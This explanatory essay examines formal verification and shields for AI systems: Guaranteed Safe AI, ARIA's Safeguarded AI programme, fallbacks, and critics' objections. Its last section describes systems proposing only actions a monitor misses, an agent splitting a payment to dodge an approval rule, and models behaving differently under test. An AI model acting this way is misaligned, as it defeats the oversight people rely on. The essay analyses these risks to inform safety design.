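Even rules that seem simple need more detail. Zheng and colleagues give the examples of keeping a safe distance and choosing a safe landing site, which both depend on the conditions and on how much uncertainty is acceptable. They suggest having foundation models draft formal rules from regulations and accident reports, then having other software and people check the drafts. Software can detect when two rules contradict each other, but a consistent rule may still leave out an exception its authors intended.

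Designers can write exact rules about which files the software agent may change, how much it may spend and whom it may contact. The agent could follow all of these rules and still convert thousands of addresses incorrectly. Another rule could require the number of records to stay the same and every postcode to match the original, which works because software can check the result of this task.

A rule against harmful advice is much harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues consider two versions:

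- The adviser must not give advice that causes harm. To check this, the guard needs a detailed model of the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.
- The adviser must not give advice that it believes to be harmful. To check this, the guard needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from the adviser's neural network.

A simpler substitute can fail once a system optimises against it. Suppose the guard blocks any answer that states a dose above the legal maximum. The adviser could still tell someone to take another tablet whenever the pain returns. That answer contains no forbidden number but can lead to the same overdose. The rule has to be more complete as the adviser gets better at finding answers that users like and the guard accepts.

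Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by building a dose calculator that takes a drug, age and weight and returns a dose from an approved table. The calculator has a small state and an exact rule, but it can't answer most of the questions people would ask a general adviser.

### Stopping halfway

Stopping is a good fallback for a rover because a stationary rover is usually safe and loses only time. Stopping is also safe for the household robot in many situations, but not while it is helping someone down the stairs. A drone can hover only until its battery runs low, and an aeroplane has to keep flying until it can land. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be unsafe, so the car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state.

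Whether a software agent can stop safely depends on the step it has reached. If the guard stops it while it is reading customer records, the records stay as they were. If the guard stops it after it has converted half of them, neither the old program nor the new one may be able to read the whole database. An agent replacing a firewall could leave the company unprotected if it is stopped after switching off the old one. In these cases, a safe fallback has to finish the change or reverse it.

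Saving regular copies makes reversal possible and can be cheap. Suppose the agent saves its workspace every T hours, each save takes s hours, and the guard restores the latest copy λ times per hour. On average, each restoration loses half an interval of work, so the share of time lost is about

s/T + λT/2

The agent loses the smallest fraction of its time when the interval between saves is T = √(2s/λ), where s is the time a save takes and λ is the rate of guard interventions. That fraction is √(2sλ). If a save takes 10 seconds and the guard intervenes once every 10 hours, the best interval is 14 minutes and the agent loses about 2.4% of its time. With one intervention per hour, the best interval is 4.5 minutes and the loss is 7.5%.

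The calculation leaves out the time it takes to restore a copy. It also assumes that the agent doesn't repeat the blocked action. If it does, it could be stopped again and again, like the delivery robot at the parked cart. Restoring the workspace can't undo a sent email or a payment, so the guard has to check such actions in advance, or the system can delay them so that someone can cancel them.

The adviser can stop at any time by refusing to answer, but refusing isn't always safe. Someone who asks what to do after an overdose could lose important minutes. A fixed message with a poison centre's number is a better fallback, and designers can prepare such messages for emergencies they foresee. For an unusual question about two rare diseases, the safest fallback may be a specialist, who isn't always available. None of these fallbacks can undo advice that someone has already followed.

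### Time to act

The household robot's general model may need seconds to choose an action, but the shield doesn't have to wait for it. A separate checker can monitor the arm many times per second and slow it down based only on its position, its speed and its distance from people. The fallback then has about as much time to act as it would on other robots of the same speed and strength.

A software agent often has more time for checks than a robot does. When an agent is converting a company's customer records, the records don't change while a proposed action waits, so the guard can spend a minute testing the action on a copy. An agent defending a network against an attack has much less time. Harm can also appear long after the action. If the conversion damages a few unusual surnames, the company might not notice until it has deleted the old records. Keeping the old records longer gives the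 company more time to recover but requires more storage.

Hours may pass between the adviser's answer and the person's decision, but the guard usually doesn't observe that decision. A hospital could have a pharmacist approve every answer before the patient reads it. At 2 minutes per answer, reviewing 1,000 answers a day would take 33 hours of pharmacist time each day, even if none needed correction.

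### The case for transfer

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that engineers can extend mathematical guarantees to much more general AI. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces either a proof of safety or an upper limit on the probability of harm. A shield uses the same parts on a smaller scale.

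The verifier can check the AI's output, so nobody has to understand the neural network that produced it. Other AI systems could help write the world model and find the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect each system to take less work over time, because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods. This is plausible for agents that work in the same kind of database, but a new type of task would still need a new world model and new specifications.

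They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is weaker support for a guarantee, because a dangerous plan needs only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every route the system might take. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot inspect.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis that set out the new plan, programme director Ammann reports that ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and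 proof. She attributes the move to faster AI progress. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected many of the capabilities it had planned to fund to become available anyway.

These reasons don't show that gatekeepers are technically impossible, but the new plan starts with software, where the conditions are easiest to meet. The programme's first focus is cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with £22 million in funding, to test whether AI can help prove properties of production software and hardware. Some of this work concerns containing AI agents. ARIA reviews further proposals quarterly, with the current cut-off on 31 October 2026, and the programme ends in late 2027.

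This focus has a good precedent. Ammann cites a project by the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified software, including the small operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Similar software could enforce the boundary of an agent's workspace. The effort needed to verify software has grown steeply with its size, and the programme is testing whether AI can change that. The programme's possible later applications include a system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller.

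In their October 2026 agenda, Zheng and colleagues apply the Simplex architecture directly to machines that use foundation models. They separate what a model can do from what it is authorized to do, and suggest fallbacks that brake, hover or limit speed.

They recommend starting with tasks whose results software can check independently, then combining verified parts into larger systems, and only later verifying more of the foundation model itself. They regard proofs about a general model's unrestricted behaviour as a distant goal and don't think safe deployment should depend on them. This supports transfer to the household robot's movements, but the agenda proposes research and doesn't measure how much performance the robot would lose.

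### The critics and their replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objects that a proof applies to a mathematical description and not to the world. For example, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

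Dickson's objection is strongest for the adviser. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation, developers would have to know who might repeat it, where, and to whom, because even a true statement can mislead people when taken out of context. Users of an online service also couldn't tell whether the proof they received belonged to the system answering them.

He expects formal methods to make cars and drones safer by checking approximate models during operation, as shields do. But he criticizes stronger claims, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's argument in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that building AI to meet provable requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled general AI.

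Dickson argued that predicting the harm from any DNA sequence might require simulating a whole human body for years. One reader replied that he had overlooked the narrower proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose machines that provably cannot produce certain known pathogens. Such a machine needs only an exact definition of the forbidden sequences, which makes the guarantee much easier to achieve, but the guarantee doesn't cover dangerous sequences outside that definition. Goldhaber and Omohundro, in *Provably Safe AI*, likewise describe Guaranteed Safe AI as a broader family of strategies than the one Tegmark and Omohundro proposed.

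In the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. An untrusted AI could supply a design together with a proof, and a small trusted program could check the proof with little computation. Another participant accepted this for the behaviour of a single program but not for its effects on other systems. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown fault in someone else's database server. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program could affect.

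Designers can prove that a software agent stays inside its workspace, but a useful agent often has to act outside it. They can restrict the agent to a few approved services, but each added service makes it more useful and the proof harder.

Narrowing the task also makes the AI less useful. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-built verified software but considers it uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. The rover and the train had narrow tasks from the start, so the measurements of their shields don't include this loss. If a company replaces a general adviser with a dose calculator, the shield may never have to intervene, but the company loses nearly everything else the adviser could do.

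Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that some limits are fundamental, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. A separate checker can avoid some of these cases by accepting only outputs in a form that is easy to check, but it would then be less permissive, because it would also reject safe outputs in other forms.

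### Errors that are not accidental

A shield with a correct model and correct measurements works whether or not the learned controller's errors are accidental. The assumption that they are accidental matters when the protection relies on error rates, tests or an incomplete rule.

Suppose a monitor misses 1% of the dangerous actions in a test. A system that can predict which actions the monitor will miss could propose only those, and all of them would get through. With the same number of dangerous proposals, the risk would be 100 times as high as estimated from the test.

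This can happen even if the system doesn't intend to deceive. Reinforcement learning can reward any action that passes the monitor and increases the return, including unsafe ones. For example, if a rule requires approval for payments above £1,000, an agent trained to finish tasks without delays could learn to split a £5,000 payment into six smaller ones. A limit on the total would prevent this, but designers would have to anticipate the problem.

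A falling intervention rate is therefore harder to interpret in a general system. On the rover, an exact rule counted unsafe actions, so a falling rate meant that the network was proposing fewer of them. With an incomplete rule or a learned monitor, the rate could also fall because the system has found harmful actions that the monitor doesn't flag. To tell the difference, testers would need an independent way to find harmful actions.

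A capable system might also behave differently during tests. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that it could recognise features that occur only in tests, in which case its test record wouldn't predict its behaviour in service. This would affect the thresholds that Zheng and colleagues propose to set by testing, and any estimate of how often the fallback will take over.

Tegmark (2023) concludes in *Provably Safe AI* that protection against a superintelligent adversary has to make harm impossible, not just try to prevent it. That standard favours exact rules over learned monitors, but it also makes every gap in the model more serious. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, which the software proofs didn't cover.

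AI-written safety rules also pose a problem because a small program can check a proof from an untrusted AI but can't determine whether the rule expresses what people meant. Ammann therefore expects people to concentrate on reviewing the rules and assumptions while AI systems do most of the proof work. How much people can safely delegate depends partly on whether the most advanced models remain steerable, which the programme treats as an open question for the years to 2030.
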